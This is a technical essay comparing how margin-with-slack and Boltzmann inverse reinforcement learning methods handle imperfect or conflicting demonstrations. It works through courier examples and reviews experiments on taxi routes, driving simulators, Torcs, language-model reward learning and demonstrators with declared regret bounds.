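The majority condition seems hard to meet for whole routes. Suppose a route has 20 junctions, each with a right and a wrong way that meet again before the next junction. A courier who goes the right way 95% of the time at each junction follows the best route from start to finish on only 36% of days.

The reward that the slack method learns from this courier depends on the task loss. In the first case, the task loss is 1 for every route that differs at all from the demonstration. Suppose the reward for the right turn at every junction is higher than the reward for a wrong turn by a small amount g. This reduces the slack by g on the 36% of days without a mistake and adds g for each wrong turn on the other days. The courier averages one wrong turn a day across all days, so the average slack rises by about 0.64g, and the method learns that right and wrong turns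 are equally good.

Now suppose the task loss counts the junctions at which two routes differ. Both the reward and the task loss are then sums over junctions, so the linear slack of a route is the sum of 20 slacks, one per junction. Each junction becomes a two-road problem with p = 0.95, and with light regularisation the right way gets a lead of 1. The method can learn the right way at each junction from the 95% majority there, even though no complete route has a majority.

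Maximum margin planning uses a graded task loss of this second kind. Ratliff and colleagues gave a related reason for it: their bound on the planner's mistakes would be much weaker under an all-or-nothing loss and would grow with the size of the map. The graded loss also weakens an objection from Ziebart and colleagues, who wrote that maximum margin planning has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly the best. No single reward does so for the courier with 20 junctions, yet the slack method still learns the right way at every junction. The objection is strongest at a junction with three or more exits where the courier takes no single exit more than half the time.

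### Contradictions that are not noise

A firm's records may show A on 60% of days because all its couriers prefer A but often make mistakes, because they share one goal but differ in skill, or because 60% of them always want A and the other 40% always want B. Both slack and the Boltzmann likelihood add up a penalty for each day without considering who drove, so each method learns the same reward in all three cases. If the couriers are split into two groups with opposed goals, the Boltzmann weight of 0.41 describes a mild preference that none of them has. Linear slack with λ = 0.1 gives A the full margin, which is wrong for the 40% who want B.

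The observer needs extra information to separate the groups, such as which days belong to the same courier. Over two days, couriers with fixed and opposed goals always repeat their choice, while a courier who chooses independently each day and takes A 60% of the time repeats the choice 52% of the time. A mixture model uses such patterns to assign each courier to a hidden group with its own reward weights, much as Ziebart and colleagues combined the path model with hidden destinations.

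## Which method has done better in direct tests on imperfect demonstrations?

Boltzmann methods have beaten margin methods in most direct tests on imperfect demonstrations. However, most of these tests date from 2007 to 2018, and in each of those the methods also differed in something besides how they treat mistakes. The most closely matched comparison, from 2025, had mixed results.

### Predicting taxi routes

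The 2008 taxi study by Ziebart and colleagues is the largest of the older tests. They collected GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and divided them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips and used a fifth of the rest to learn one set of reward weights for all the drivers. For each of the other 7,403 trips, they gave each method the start and destination and compared its predicted route with the one the driver took.

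| Method | Average share of route distance matched | Trips matched at 90% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, with nothing learned | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action model, highest-reward route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Path model | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The path model matched at least 90% of the route on about 475 more trips than maximum margin planning did. Its lead over every other method was statistically significant. Compared with the fastest route, maximum margin planning raised the average share of distance matched by 2.9 percentage points, and the path model raised it by 6.4.

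This lead comes from better reward weights. The path model's most likely route is the one with the highest reward, so both methods predict by planning with learned weights. The action model's weights also predicted better than those from maximum margin planning when a planner used them in the same way. The scoring shouldn't have disadvantaged the margin method, because its usual task loss is close to what the study measured.

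The taxi results fit Ziebart and colleagues' objection that margin methods struggle when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly the best, but they do not show that this caused the gap. The researchers did not vary the quality of the demonstrations, and they discarded trips that were too noisy or went round in circles, so the data for every method lacked some of the worst examples. To save time, they also trained the path model on a limited class of reasonably good routes. That restriction, or the way they kept the weights small, could explain part of its lead.

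Nobody knew the drivers' true reward weights, so the study could only measure how well each method predicted their routes. If a driver habitually takes a slow road by mistake, a method that predicts the slow road scores better on that trip than one that correctly infers that the driver wants to save time and so predicts a faster road.

### Recovering a known reward

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir compared their Bayesian method with Ng and Russell's algorithm in simulation. They generated random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and drew each state's reward from a Gaussian distribution. Because they knew the true rewards, they could check how well each method recovered them.

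Ramachandran and Amir used two kinds of imperfect expert. The first learned its policy by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. They controlled the learning rate so that this expert came reasonably close to the optimal policy without reaching it. The second planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, slightly fewer than it needed, so it ignored rewards beyond that point.

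The Bayesian method learned rewards closer to the true ones, and policies based on them lost less reward. Ramachandran and Amir show the results as graphs and describe the improvement as substantial. Neither expert chose its actions by the Boltzmann rule, and the short-sighted planner's mistakes were systematic. The result is therefore some evidence that the action model can work despite errors it does not describe exactly, at least when the expert is close to optimal.

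The experiment shows that a method that allows for mistakes can beat one that does not. It is not evidence against slack, because Ng and Russell's algorithm assumes an optimal expert and has no slack variables. A margin method with slack might also have beaten that algorithm.

The two methods also start with different assumptions about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, when the expert is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the algorithm therefore implicitly assumes sparse rewards, with most states worth almost nothing. That assumption was wrong for the test problems, where every state had its own Gaussian reward. The Bayesian method used a uniform prior, which does not assume sparsity.

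In another experiment in the same paper, Ramachandran and Amir generated adventure games in which a player looks for treasure and avoids guards, and varied only the Bayesian method's prior. A prior that favored related rewards for similar states gave clearly better results than a uniform or Gaussian prior. Part of the Bayesian method's lead over Ng and Russell's algorithm could therefore come from its prior rather than its noise model.

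### Separating noise from a nonlinear reward

In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), Levine, Popović and Koltun ran a broader comparison. Their method uses the same Boltzmann model as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning but does not require the reward to be a weighted sum of features. It represents the reward as a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of an unknown curve or surface, and learns which features matter. When it is compared with an ordinary margin method, the two therefore differ in both the noise model and the form of the reward.

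The other methods they tested help to separate the two changes.

| | Linear reward | Nonlinear reward |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann model | Maximum entropy | Gaussian-process method |
| Margin method | Maximum margin planning, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | FIRL, boosted maximum margin planning, LEARCH |

FIRL is an earlier method by Levine and colleagues that builds new features from the ones it receives, and LEARCH is the algorithm from *Learning to Search*. Comparing methods in the same column roughly shows the effect of the noise model, and comparing methods in the same row roughly shows the effect of the nonlinear reward.

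Levine and colleagues designed both of their test environments so that a linear reward would fit poorly. In the first, a grid with coloured objects, a position was good if it was close to objects of two colours and bad if it was close to only the first. In the second, a simulated three-lane highway, the driver should go as fast as possible, but never more than twice the speed of traffic when near a police vehicle. No fixed weight on speed can express this rule, because high speed is good on most of the road but bad near police.

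They scored each method by the regret of its learned policy under the true reward. For every method, they used the best policy under the learned reward, because sampling actions from a Boltzmann policy would have unfairly penalised the margin methods. They also tested each learned reward on four new environments, where a reward built on the wrong features would do badly.

The Gaussian-process method did best overall. On the grid, with 16 or more demonstrations, its policies performed as well as the policy for the true reward. On the highway with discrete features, its lead was modest on the training road and large on new roads. Plain maximum entropy uses the same noise model, so most of the difference between these two methods comes from the form of the reward. Levine and colleagues expected the two methods to perform about equally well if the reward was linear in the available features.

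The comparison with FIRL better shows how the methods handle mistakes, since both can learn nonlinear rewards. On part of the grid, FIRL learned an overly complicated reward under which the imperfect demonstrations would have been optimal. When demonstrations conflict, a linear reward may collapse to zero, but a flexible reward can instead fit each mistake as if it were correct. Levine and colleagues thought the suboptimal demonstrations probably caused FIRL's poor results. However, FIRL also builds its nonlinear reward differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise model.

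Maximum entropy, the Gaussian-process method and FIRL all did consistently better than the remaining margin methods, including maximum margin planning. Maximum entropy, a linear Boltzmann method, therefore had lower regret than maximum margin planning, a linear method with slack. The taxi study could not measure regret.

However, Levine and colleagues sampled their synthetic demonstrations from the maximum entropy policy, so the Boltzmann methods had exactly the right model of the demonstrator's mistakes. A real demonstrator's mistakes may not fit that model.

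The human demonstrations are better evidence. People drove in the highway simulator and tried to follow the police rule, so the researchers knew what the drivers intended. The Gaussian-process method again recovered the intended behaviour more accurately than the earlier methods. It did about as well as it had on synthetic driving, which Levine and colleagues took as a sign that its noise model reasonably reflects human error. The evidence is still narrow because the drivers performed simple tasks in one simulator.

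### Demonstrations with recorded rewards

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, tested learning from demonstrations that they had deliberately made worse. Unlike in inverse reinforcement learning, each demonstration included the reward that followed every action. The programs learned action values (Q) and could then improve by practising in the environment.

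One of the methods was deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD). It combines a hinge loss, which favours the demonstrated action over the alternatives, with a loss that fits its Q-values to the recorded rewards.

Gao and colleagues' own method, the normalised actor-critic, has no separate term for imitation. It uses a Boltzmann policy and defines the soft value of a state as

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ_a exp(βQ(s, a)).

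The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the logarithm of the action's probability, divided by β. The main update compares Q(s, a) with a new estimate, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state. The update makes the demonstrated action more probable if the new estimate is higher and less probable if it is lower. The method can therefore learn that a demonstrated action was bad.

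To create imperfect demonstrations, Gao and colleagues had a trained program drive in the racing game Torcs and, on some moves, made it take the action it rated worst. They produced three data sets, in which 30%, 50% and 80% of the actions were chosen this way. The normalised method did better than DQfD on all three, although they report the results only as graphs. They also recorded three non-experts playing for three hours each. DQfD learned faster from these recordings at first, but the normalised method soon overtook it.

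These results do not show that a Boltzmann model of mistakes is better than slack. A Boltzmann demonstrator takes the worst action less often than any other, so the corrupted data do not fit the model. When the demonstrator takes the worst action 80% of the time, any method that learns only from choices will tend to rate that action as the best. The normalised method avoided this because it used the recorded rewards.

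The results for behaviour cloning in the same test support this reading. Behaviour cloning fits a policy that makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible, using the same kind of formula as the Boltzmann action model, but it ignores the recorded rewards. The corrupted actions hurt it even more than they hurt DQfD, so the formula by itself gave no protection. DQfD's lead does not show that a hinge loss is safer either, because DQfD also had the recorded rewards to learn from.

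A smaller experiment shows how the hinge loss caused harm. Gao and colleagues demonstrated only the longer of two routes to a goal on a grid. Both DQfD and the normalised method learned to take it. After practice in the environment, the normalised method switched to the shorter route, but DQfD stayed on the longer one because its hinge loss continued to favour the demonstrated actions.

The normalised method also did better in Torcs when the demonstrator chose only 1% of its moves at random. Some of its advantage on the corrupted data may therefore have had little to do with the demonstrator's mistakes.

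### A closer match on language models

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used inverse reinforcement learning to study what language models learn from fine-tuning. They treated the outputs of a model trained to avoid toxic text as expert demonstrations and inferred a reward with a margin method. To test robustness, they added random noise to the learned reward scores. Small amounts did little damage, but this test does not show how the method performs when the demonstrations themselves contain mistakes.

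*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, includes both kinds of method. They fine-tuned language models using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they could compare the learned scores with the true ones. For each of 20,000 prompts, they paired an output from the fine-tuned model with one from the original model and treated the fine-tuned model's output as preferred.

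Let Δ be the learned reward of the preferred text minus that of the other text. The margin method minimises the average of max(0, 0.8 − Δ), which is a linear hinge loss with a margin of 0.8. The entropy method minimises the average of ln(1 + exp(−Δ)), which is the negative log-probability of the preferred text under a Boltzmann model with β = 1.

Patel and colleagues trained both methods on the same pairs, with the same text representation and the same small neural network. They also tested failure-aware versions, which add a second part to the reward and train it on pairs that the learned reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, using a larger margin or a lower temperature (a higher β). They found these pairs either from the learned scores or with the help of true toxicity labels.

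The results below are for Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter language model. F1 measures how well the reward classifies texts. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen preferred text scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. STARC measures the distance between the learned and true rewards after removing differences of scale and starting point, so lower is better.

| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC |
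|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware margin, true labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware entropy, true labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware margin, learned scores | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware entropy, learned scores | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The plain entropy method has the higher F1, but the plain margin method ranks texts slightly better (AUC) and recovers a reward closer to the true one (STARC). The differences in AUC and STARC are small but larger than the reported variation. STARC is the most relevant of the three measures for learning a reward.

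The entropy method scores better on all three measures in both failure-aware versions. This is weaker evidence about the noise model, because a larger margin and a lower temperature are different changes and may not be equally strong. The version based on learned scores classifies texts best, but its rewards are further from the true ones than those of either plain method. Patel and colleagues write that this version has the lowest STARC error, but their table shows the opposite.

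Slack and Boltzmann models also allow a reward to conflict with some of the demonstrations, whereas the failure-aware approach emphasizes those cases in training. This helps if the reward is wrong and the pair is right, but if the fine-tuned model produced the worse text, the added emphasis will train the mistake into the reward. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method may treat an ambiguous preference as an error.

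This experiment offers only limited evidence about imperfect demonstrators. Patel and colleagues varied how many pairs contrasted a toxic text with a non-toxic one, and every method recovered worse rewards when such pairs were scarce. Many of the remaining pairs contained two non-toxic texts, so they were uninformative but not necessarily wrong. Each comparison also had only two options, so the experiment could not show that slack fails when no option has a majority.

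### The comparison that is still missing

Recent overviews tend to favour entropy methods for learning from imperfect behaviour. Gammelli and colleagues call margin methods highly effective when one reward is clearly better than the alternatives, and suggest maximum entropy methods for some other cases. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists robustness to suboptimal demonstrations among the advantages of maximum causal entropy.

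Papers often compare new methods only with other probabilistic ones. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses maximum entropy as its baseline, and so do Kim and colleagues in their 2026 grid-world test with many weak demonstrators. Neither comparison shows whether a margin method with well-chosen slack would have done better.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare slack variables with a Boltzmann model under varied demonstrator mistakes while keeping everything else the same. A simulation could do this by giving both methods the same features and candidate paths, tuning each method's regularisation, and measuring regret under a known reward. The demonstrators would need to make several kinds of mistake, because demonstrations drawn only from a Boltzmann policy would favour the Boltzmann method.

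## What happens when demonstrators differ in skill?

When demonstrators want the same thing but differ in skill, pooling their demonstrations can make both slack-variable and Boltzmann models learn the opposite of what they want. The observer can avoid this with outside information about who is skilled. The demonstrations alone may not show this, because someone who makes the same mistake every time looks like an expert with the opposite preference.

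Suppose a firm has four couriers who drive equally often. Road A is better than road B by 1, and all four want to take the better road. One courier is skilled and takes A on 90% of days. The other three never learned where to turn for A, so they always take B. The observer knows only that w lies between −1 and 1.

Demonstrators chose A on 22.5% of days in the pooled record. With β = 1 for everyone, the Boltzmann likelihood peaks at w = ln(0.225/0.775) ≈ −1.24, so the best w in the allowed range is −1. Without regularisation, linear slack also gives w = −1, because its average over the record is 1 + 0.55w. Both methods therefore give B the largest possible advantage over A.

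This example is a numerical case of a result that Kim and colleagues proved for Boltzmann models whose β values the observer fixes beforehand. A lower β for the bad couriers reduces their influence but doesn't remove it. With β = 0.1 for the three bad couriers and β = 1 for the good one, the model learns the correct weight, 1. With nine bad couriers at β = 0.1, it favours B again. For any positive β, enough bad couriers will make the model favour B.

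### Declared bounds on regret

Kim and colleagues propose a method that does not depend on how many bad demonstrators there are. For each demonstrator, the observer declares a suboptimality bound ε, an upper limit on that demonstrator's regret. The method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator's regret is within their bound.

The good courier has a regret of 0.1w if w is positive and 0.9|w| if w is negative, so a bound of 0.1 limits w to between −0.11 and 1. A bad courier has a regret of w if w is positive and zero otherwise, so a bound of 1 allows the whole range of w. The four bounds together leave w between −0.11 and 1, and this range would be the same with three hundred bad couriers under the same bound.

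The method returns a set of rewards, but a cautious robot can still choose road A, because A loses at most 0.11 under any reward in the set, while B could lose 1.

For problems with many states, Kim and colleagues turn the bounds into a linear programme that searches for a reward and a value for each state. Each state's value must be at least the reward of any action there plus the discounted value of what follows, so it is an upper limit on the reward anyone can obtain from that state. If the average value of the starting states exceeds a demonstrator's reward by at most ε, the demonstrator's regret is also at most ε. The same state values work for every demonstrator because the best available behaviour doesn't depend on who is demonstrating.

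An earlier version of the idea needed one optimal expert. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) combined that expert's policy with those of weaker experts whose regret had known upper limits. If an optimal courier always takes A, we learn that w is at least 0. If a weaker courier always takes B with a regret of at most 0.3, we also learn that w is at most 0.3, a limit on how much the choice matters that we can't get from the optimal courier's record. They found that a weaker expert narrows the set of possible rewards substantially only if it acts differently from the optimal expert but performs almost as well.

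### A budget instead of a price

Maximum margin planning penalizes slack, but a demonstration can miss its margin by any amount if this reduces the total penalty. Lowering w by 0.1 raises the good courier's average slack by 0.08 but reduces the slack of the three bad couriers by 0.3 in total, so the method keeps lowering w.

A declared bound places no penalty on a demonstrator's regret up to ε and rules out any reward under which that regret exceeds ε, however well the reward fits the other demonstrators. The observer sets ε before fitting the reward, whereas slack is a result of the fit. The bound also applies to regret itself, with no task loss added.

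A budget only makes sense once the scale of the reward is fixed. Kim and colleagues fix it by requiring rewards to be non-negative and add up to one, which keeps w between −1 and 1 when there are two roads.

The neural-network version reintroduces a penalty. It squares the amount by which each demonstrator's regret exceeds ε and averages the result over the demonstrators. This resembles penalising squared slack, except that regret up to ε is not penalised. As long as the bounds are true, the correct reward incurs no penalty, even if most of the demonstrators are bad. If some bounds are too tight, however, the number of demonstrators matters again, because the method trades one violation against another.

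### When a declared bound is false

The guarantees assume that every declared bound is true. Suppose the observer overestimates the skill of the three bad couriers and declares a bound of 0.1 for each. Their regret is w when w is positive, so w can now be at most 0.1. The remaining range, −0.11 to 0.1, excludes the true value of 1. This removes most of what distinguished A from B, and a false bound on just one bad courier would have had the same effect.

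The method gives no warning when this happens. Under the trivial reward w = 0, every demonstrator has zero regret, so it satisfies every bound and the set never becomes empty. An observer who sees a narrow range around zero could easily conclude that the roads are about equally good.

Bounds that are too loose are safer but less useful. If the observer raises the good courier's bound from 0.1 to 0.9, w can be anything from −1 to 1, so the observer learns nothing from the record. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the true limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose bounds and gradually tightening them while monitoring validation performance and violations of the bounds. This requires some way to recognise good performance other than the reward being learned.

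One outside source of information is a calibration task. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated a person's β from how well they pursued four known rewards, with five responses to each, before learning an unknown reward. An observer could measure regret in the same way, although a courier who does well on a calibration route may still not know the turning for A. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) makes an assumption similar to a declared bound by giving each teacher a different β and treating all the values as known in advance.

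### What the surviving rewards guarantee

Kim and colleagues judge the set by the regret of truly optimal behaviour under the rewards left in it. In the courier example, always taking A is optimal, and its regret is at most 0.11 for any w between −0.11 and 1.

This regret has two proven upper limits. One applies when some demonstrator, or some mixture of them, comes close to optimal behaviour. It equals the sum of the differences between how often the mixture and the optimal policy take each action, plus the mixture's average bound. For the good courier alone, the differences are 0.1 for A and 0.1 for B, and the bound is 0.1, so the limit is 0.3, well above the actual regret of 0.11.

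The other limit needs no near-optimal demonstrator, but the demonstrators must cover enough different behaviour that each seriously wrong reward violates at least one of their bounds. Those bounds must also be close to the demonstrators' actual regret under some correct reward.

Suppose a courier route has three junctions. At each one the correct turn is better by ⅓, and the observer knows that the sizes of the three weights add up to 1. Three couriers each take the wrong turn at a different junction and the correct turn at the other two, so each has a true regret of ⅓. If the observer declares a regret bound of exactly ⅓ for each courier, only the true weights satisfy all three bounds, even though no courier drives optimally. Suppose four more couriers then make the same mistake as the first. The pooled record now shows the wrong turn at the first junction five times out of seven, which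 counts as evidence for that turn in both slack and Boltzmann models, but the declared bounds still rule out everything except the true weights.

A robot can act badly even when the weight it plans with gives optimal behaviour a low regret. Under w = −0.11, always taking A has a regret of only 0.11, but a robot that plans with this weight takes B every day and loses 1 under the true reward.

The robot could end up with this weight because the method must select one reward from the set. Kim and colleagues select the reward that gives the demonstrators' average behaviour the largest lead over a baseline policy, which they assume is much worse. When no natural baseline is available, they suggest using a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. In the courier example, this baseline takes A half the time and the average courier takes it 22.5% of the time, so the lead is −0.275w, which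 is largest at w = −0.11. If the baseline instead always takes B, the lead is 0.225w and the method selects w = 1.

The random baseline fails because it is better than the average courier, which violates the assumption. The number of bad demonstrators does not change the set in this example, but it changes the average, which affects the choice within the set.

### Grid-world and tool-use experiments

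Kim and colleagues compared declared bounds with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, each with an entrance and an exit. Demonstrators can use the portals they know about on the way to the goal, and they behave as if the others did not exist. Each demonstrator provided 100 paths of up to 40 steps.

In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, different from the others', so adding demonstrators increased coverage without improving anyone's skill. The table shows the regret of behaving optimally under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

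| Demonstrators | Number | Declared bounds | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Each knows one more portal | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Each knows one different portal | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The second test is more impressive. With declared bounds, twenty poor demonstrators who knew different things were almost as useful as a group that included an optimal one. Maximum entropy barely improved, because nineteen of the twenty demonstrators ignored any given portal.

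The maximum entropy method may have done worse than it could have, because Kim and colleagues fixed β at 1 for every demonstrator. With the reward scale also fixed, β = 1 can make skilled behaviour impossible to represent. In the courier example, even with w = 1 the model predicts that the courier takes A on only 73% of days, but the good courier takes it on 90%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well maximum entropy would do with a β tuned to the task or fitted to each demonstrator.

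The declared bounds were also the same for every demonstrator, at ε = 0.1, so this method had no information about who was more skilled either. Its advantage must come from something else, such as intersecting the constraints or comparing the demonstrators with a baseline. The experiment did not separate these effects or test what happens when a declared bound is false.

The second experiment used the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each task was an arithmetic question that required one to five calls to tools for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers. Each of the five demonstrators knew only one tool and wrote a placeholder wherever the answer needed another. The researchers checked how often the trained model scored a correct answer higher than an answer with one wrong tool name.

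Declared bounds had an average win rate of 0.702, rising from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 0.323, which is worse than guessing. Kim and colleagues explain that maximum entropy fitted the combined data, in which most tool calls were wrong.

The baseline probably gave the declared-bound method a considerable advantage. The baseline answers had the placeholder at every step, and the demonstrators' mistakes used the same placeholder. When the method compared the demonstrations with the baseline, the mistakes largely cancelled out and the correct tool calls remained. Maximum entropy had no bad answers to compare against. The result supports the procedure as a whole but is weak evidence for the bounds themselves.

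### Estimating skill from the same record

The observer could try to learn each demonstrator's skill instead of assuming it in advance. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić did this for one person at a time in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (2020). They defined expertise as the ability to choose actions that best fit the person's own objective, and inferred that objective together with the level of randomness in the person's choices. In simulations, their errors were on average about a hundred times smaller than when they assumed the wrong objective and expertise.

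The natural extension to several demonstrators, fitting a separate β to each with one shared w, fails for the four couriers. If w is positive, the best fit gives the good courier a β that predicts A on 90% of days and gives the bad couriers β = 0, so the model treats each of their choices as a coin flip. If w is negative, the bad couriers get a very large β, which predicts their choices perfectly, and the model treats only the good courier's choices as coin flips.

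The negative w fits much better. For each day on which all four couriers drive, it makes the record about 5.5 times as likely as a positive w does, and after ten days about 27 million times as likely. Even a single bad courier who always takes B would be enough to make the model favour B, because 100% consistency is easier to predict than 90%. Fitted β values measure how consistent people are, so someone who is consistently wrong can get as high a β as someone skilled.

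*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) adds a second kind of error to the model. Each demonstrator has a β and a personal bias, a set of numbers added to the shared reward weights. The method alternates between predicting each demonstrator's behaviour and adjusting the estimates. The shared weights move towards the demonstrators' observed feature counts, and demonstrators with a higher β have more influence. A penalty on the biases stops the model from fitting everyone's behaviour with personal biases alone and leaving the shared reward at zero.

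A grid-world experiment covered 121 combinations of noise and bias, with five demonstrators for each. On average, the learned policy performed 30.3% better than one from standard maximum entropy, which treats all demonstrations as coming from one expert. The largest gains came when demonstrators acted consistently on badly biased rewards. Another experiment used two Atari games, Space Invaders and Qbert, with demonstrations from both a trained program and human players. There, the method scored 17% higher than IQ, the inverse reinforcement learning method it builds on, and 41% higher than ILEED, an earlier method that estimates expertise but copies actions without modelling their consequences.

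These gains are consistent with the courier example. In the grid world, Beliaev and Pedarsani drew each demonstrator's bias at random around zero, so their mistakes tended to cancel out, whereas the three bad couriers all make the same mistake. Suppose the good courier's behaviour implies a personal weight of 1, and each bad courier's implies −1. The shared weight that minimises the total squared bias is then −0.5, which still favours B. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that rewards other than the true one also maximise their likelihood, so they cannot guarantee that the method finds the true reward.

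β can also be negative, which lets the model describe someone who reliably chooses the worse option. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applies this to paid workers who compare pairs of items. The method learns a β between −1 and 1 for each worker, together with the items' rewards. The paper reports that it remained accurate when many workers were random or adversarial.

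If β can be negative, however, the couriers' record fits equally well whether A is better and the bad couriers have a negative β, or B is better and the good courier has a negative β. This is because reversing the sign of w and of every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Choosing between these explanations requires something besides the likelihood, such as an assumption that most people are trying to choose well, but that assumption would give the wrong answer here.

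A small amount of outside information can be enough. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models each demonstrator's data as a mixture of actions from one optimal and one suboptimal policy, in proportions that vary by person. A classifier is trained to predict which demonstrator took an action, and its predictions are used to estimate the proportions and score each action. This method can also confuse good with bad, so an expert checks a few of its labels. Five checks were enough in the main tests, and a single check worked about as well. For the couriers, an expert would only have to confirm once that A is the better road.

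Pan and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with six demonstrators, whose actions were optimal between 10% and 90% of the time. On a four-legged robot, the learned policy earned 6,085 points. The best competing method without access to the optimal subset earned 1,744, and a method trained only on the optimal actions earned 5,660. The data matched the kind of mixture that the method assumes, which probably helped.

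The method had more trouble when the demonstrators were similar in skill, because knowing who produced an action then reveals little about its quality. When between 5% and 15% of each demonstrator's actions were optimal, only 43% to 79% of the actions the method initially labelled as optimal really were. Further training with practice in the environment raised these figures to between 88% and almost 100%.

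### Margins between ranked experts

It may be easier to know which demonstrator is better than to know by how much. If the observer of the four couriers knows only that the good courier earns more than the others, then 0.9w must be greater than 0, so A is better. Kim and colleagues show how to add such comparisons to their method as linear constraints. For example, if the good courier earns at least 0.45 more than the others, w must be at least 0.5.

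Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, built a margin method entirely from rankings. The observer ranks the demonstrators, and the method chooses reward weights, of size at most 1, that maximise the gaps between neighbouring ranks. A slack variable allows a demonstrator to violate a gap, with a penalty. For the couriers, the gap between the good one and the others is 0.9w, so the method learns w = 1. Slack here allows for errors in the ranking, whereas in maximum margin planning it allows for a demonstration that fails to beat its alternatives.

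Weaker demonstrators can also reveal differences that an expert's behaviour does not. A courier who always takes the best road does not show which of the other two roads is worse. Castro and colleagues illustrated this on a 16 × 16 grid where even rows were better than odd ones, although the optimal policy did not show it. They gave their method four ranks of demonstrator, including some who followed the odd rows. Its policies performed at least 20% better than those from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which saw only the expert. Castro and colleagues report similar results against maximum margin planning but give no figures.

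They also applied the method to GPS records from Hangzhou taxis, ranking drivers by how little of the day they spent without a passenger. They learned a reward from three ranks of ten drivers each and used it to calculate the value of each road, the total discounted reward a driver could expect from there onwards. The value was high near the airport, bus stations and hospitals, and low on mountain roads. These results are plausible, but the researchers had no true reward to compare them with. A conference rejected the paper in 2011, and Castro posted it almost unchanged in 2019, so the evidence for this method is thinner than for the others.

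Rankings can mislead if they leave out important comparisons. Kim and colleagues give an example with a method that assigns a Boltzmann probability to each comparison. Suppose there are three roads, A, B and C, and A is the best. One courier always takes A, two take B on 95% of days and A on the rest, and a fourth always takes C. The observer knows only that each of the first three does better than the fourth. If the rewards are non-negative and add up to one, the likelihood is highest when B has all the reward, because two of the three comparisons are mostly between B and C. Castro and colleagues' method would give A and B equal rewards, because it maximises the smallest lead that any of the first three couriers has over the fourth.

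There may also be no strict ranking of demonstrators. In the grid-world test where each demonstrator knew a different portal, none was clearly better than the others overall. A method that uses declared bounds can still learn from such demonstrators, because each bound limits one demonstrator's regret regardless of how it compares with anyone else's.

Castro and colleagues suggest using slack to find mistakes in the ranking. A demonstrator with positive slack may be ranked wrongly, so the observer can remove or re-rank the demonstrator with the most slack. When they tried to learn good driving routes from taxi drivers, they had trouble ranking the drivers reliably, and removing outliers this way greatly improved the results.

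## What goes wrong when slack is the wrong treatment of the error?

Slack works well for small errors that point in different directions. When the errors share a direction, or when no reward built from the available features could make a demonstration optimal, the method can reduce the penalty only by distorting the reward. This problem arose in maximum margin planning and led its developers to change the algorithm. Researchers in operations research have proved that some methods that minimise slack converge to the wrong answer even with unlimited data.

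### Paths that no reward can make optimal

In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues write that many human demonstrations are bad enough to harm what the robot learns, even with slack. People often draw paths a few percent longer than necessary. Some of these paths are unachievable, meaning no reward the features allow would make them optimal. One example was a path that curved widely around obstacles over uniform ground.

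Suppose a person crosses a field of uniform grass in 12 cells when 10 would be enough. Let w be the reward for a cell of grass, which must be negative for the planner to work. The total reward is 12w for the demonstration and 10w for the shortest path. Ignoring the margin, the slack is −2w, which is 6 at w = −3 and 0.2 at w = −0.1. The method can reduce this slack only by moving w towards zero. With a step size of α, each update adds 2α to w, however close w already is to zero.

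The margin can stop the slide, but the stopping point depends on the size of the task loss, not on how the person feels about grass. If the task loss is 1 for every cell off the demonstrated path, the slide stops at about w = −1. If w moves any closer to zero, the loss-augmented planner gains by leaving the demonstrated path, which increases the slack again.

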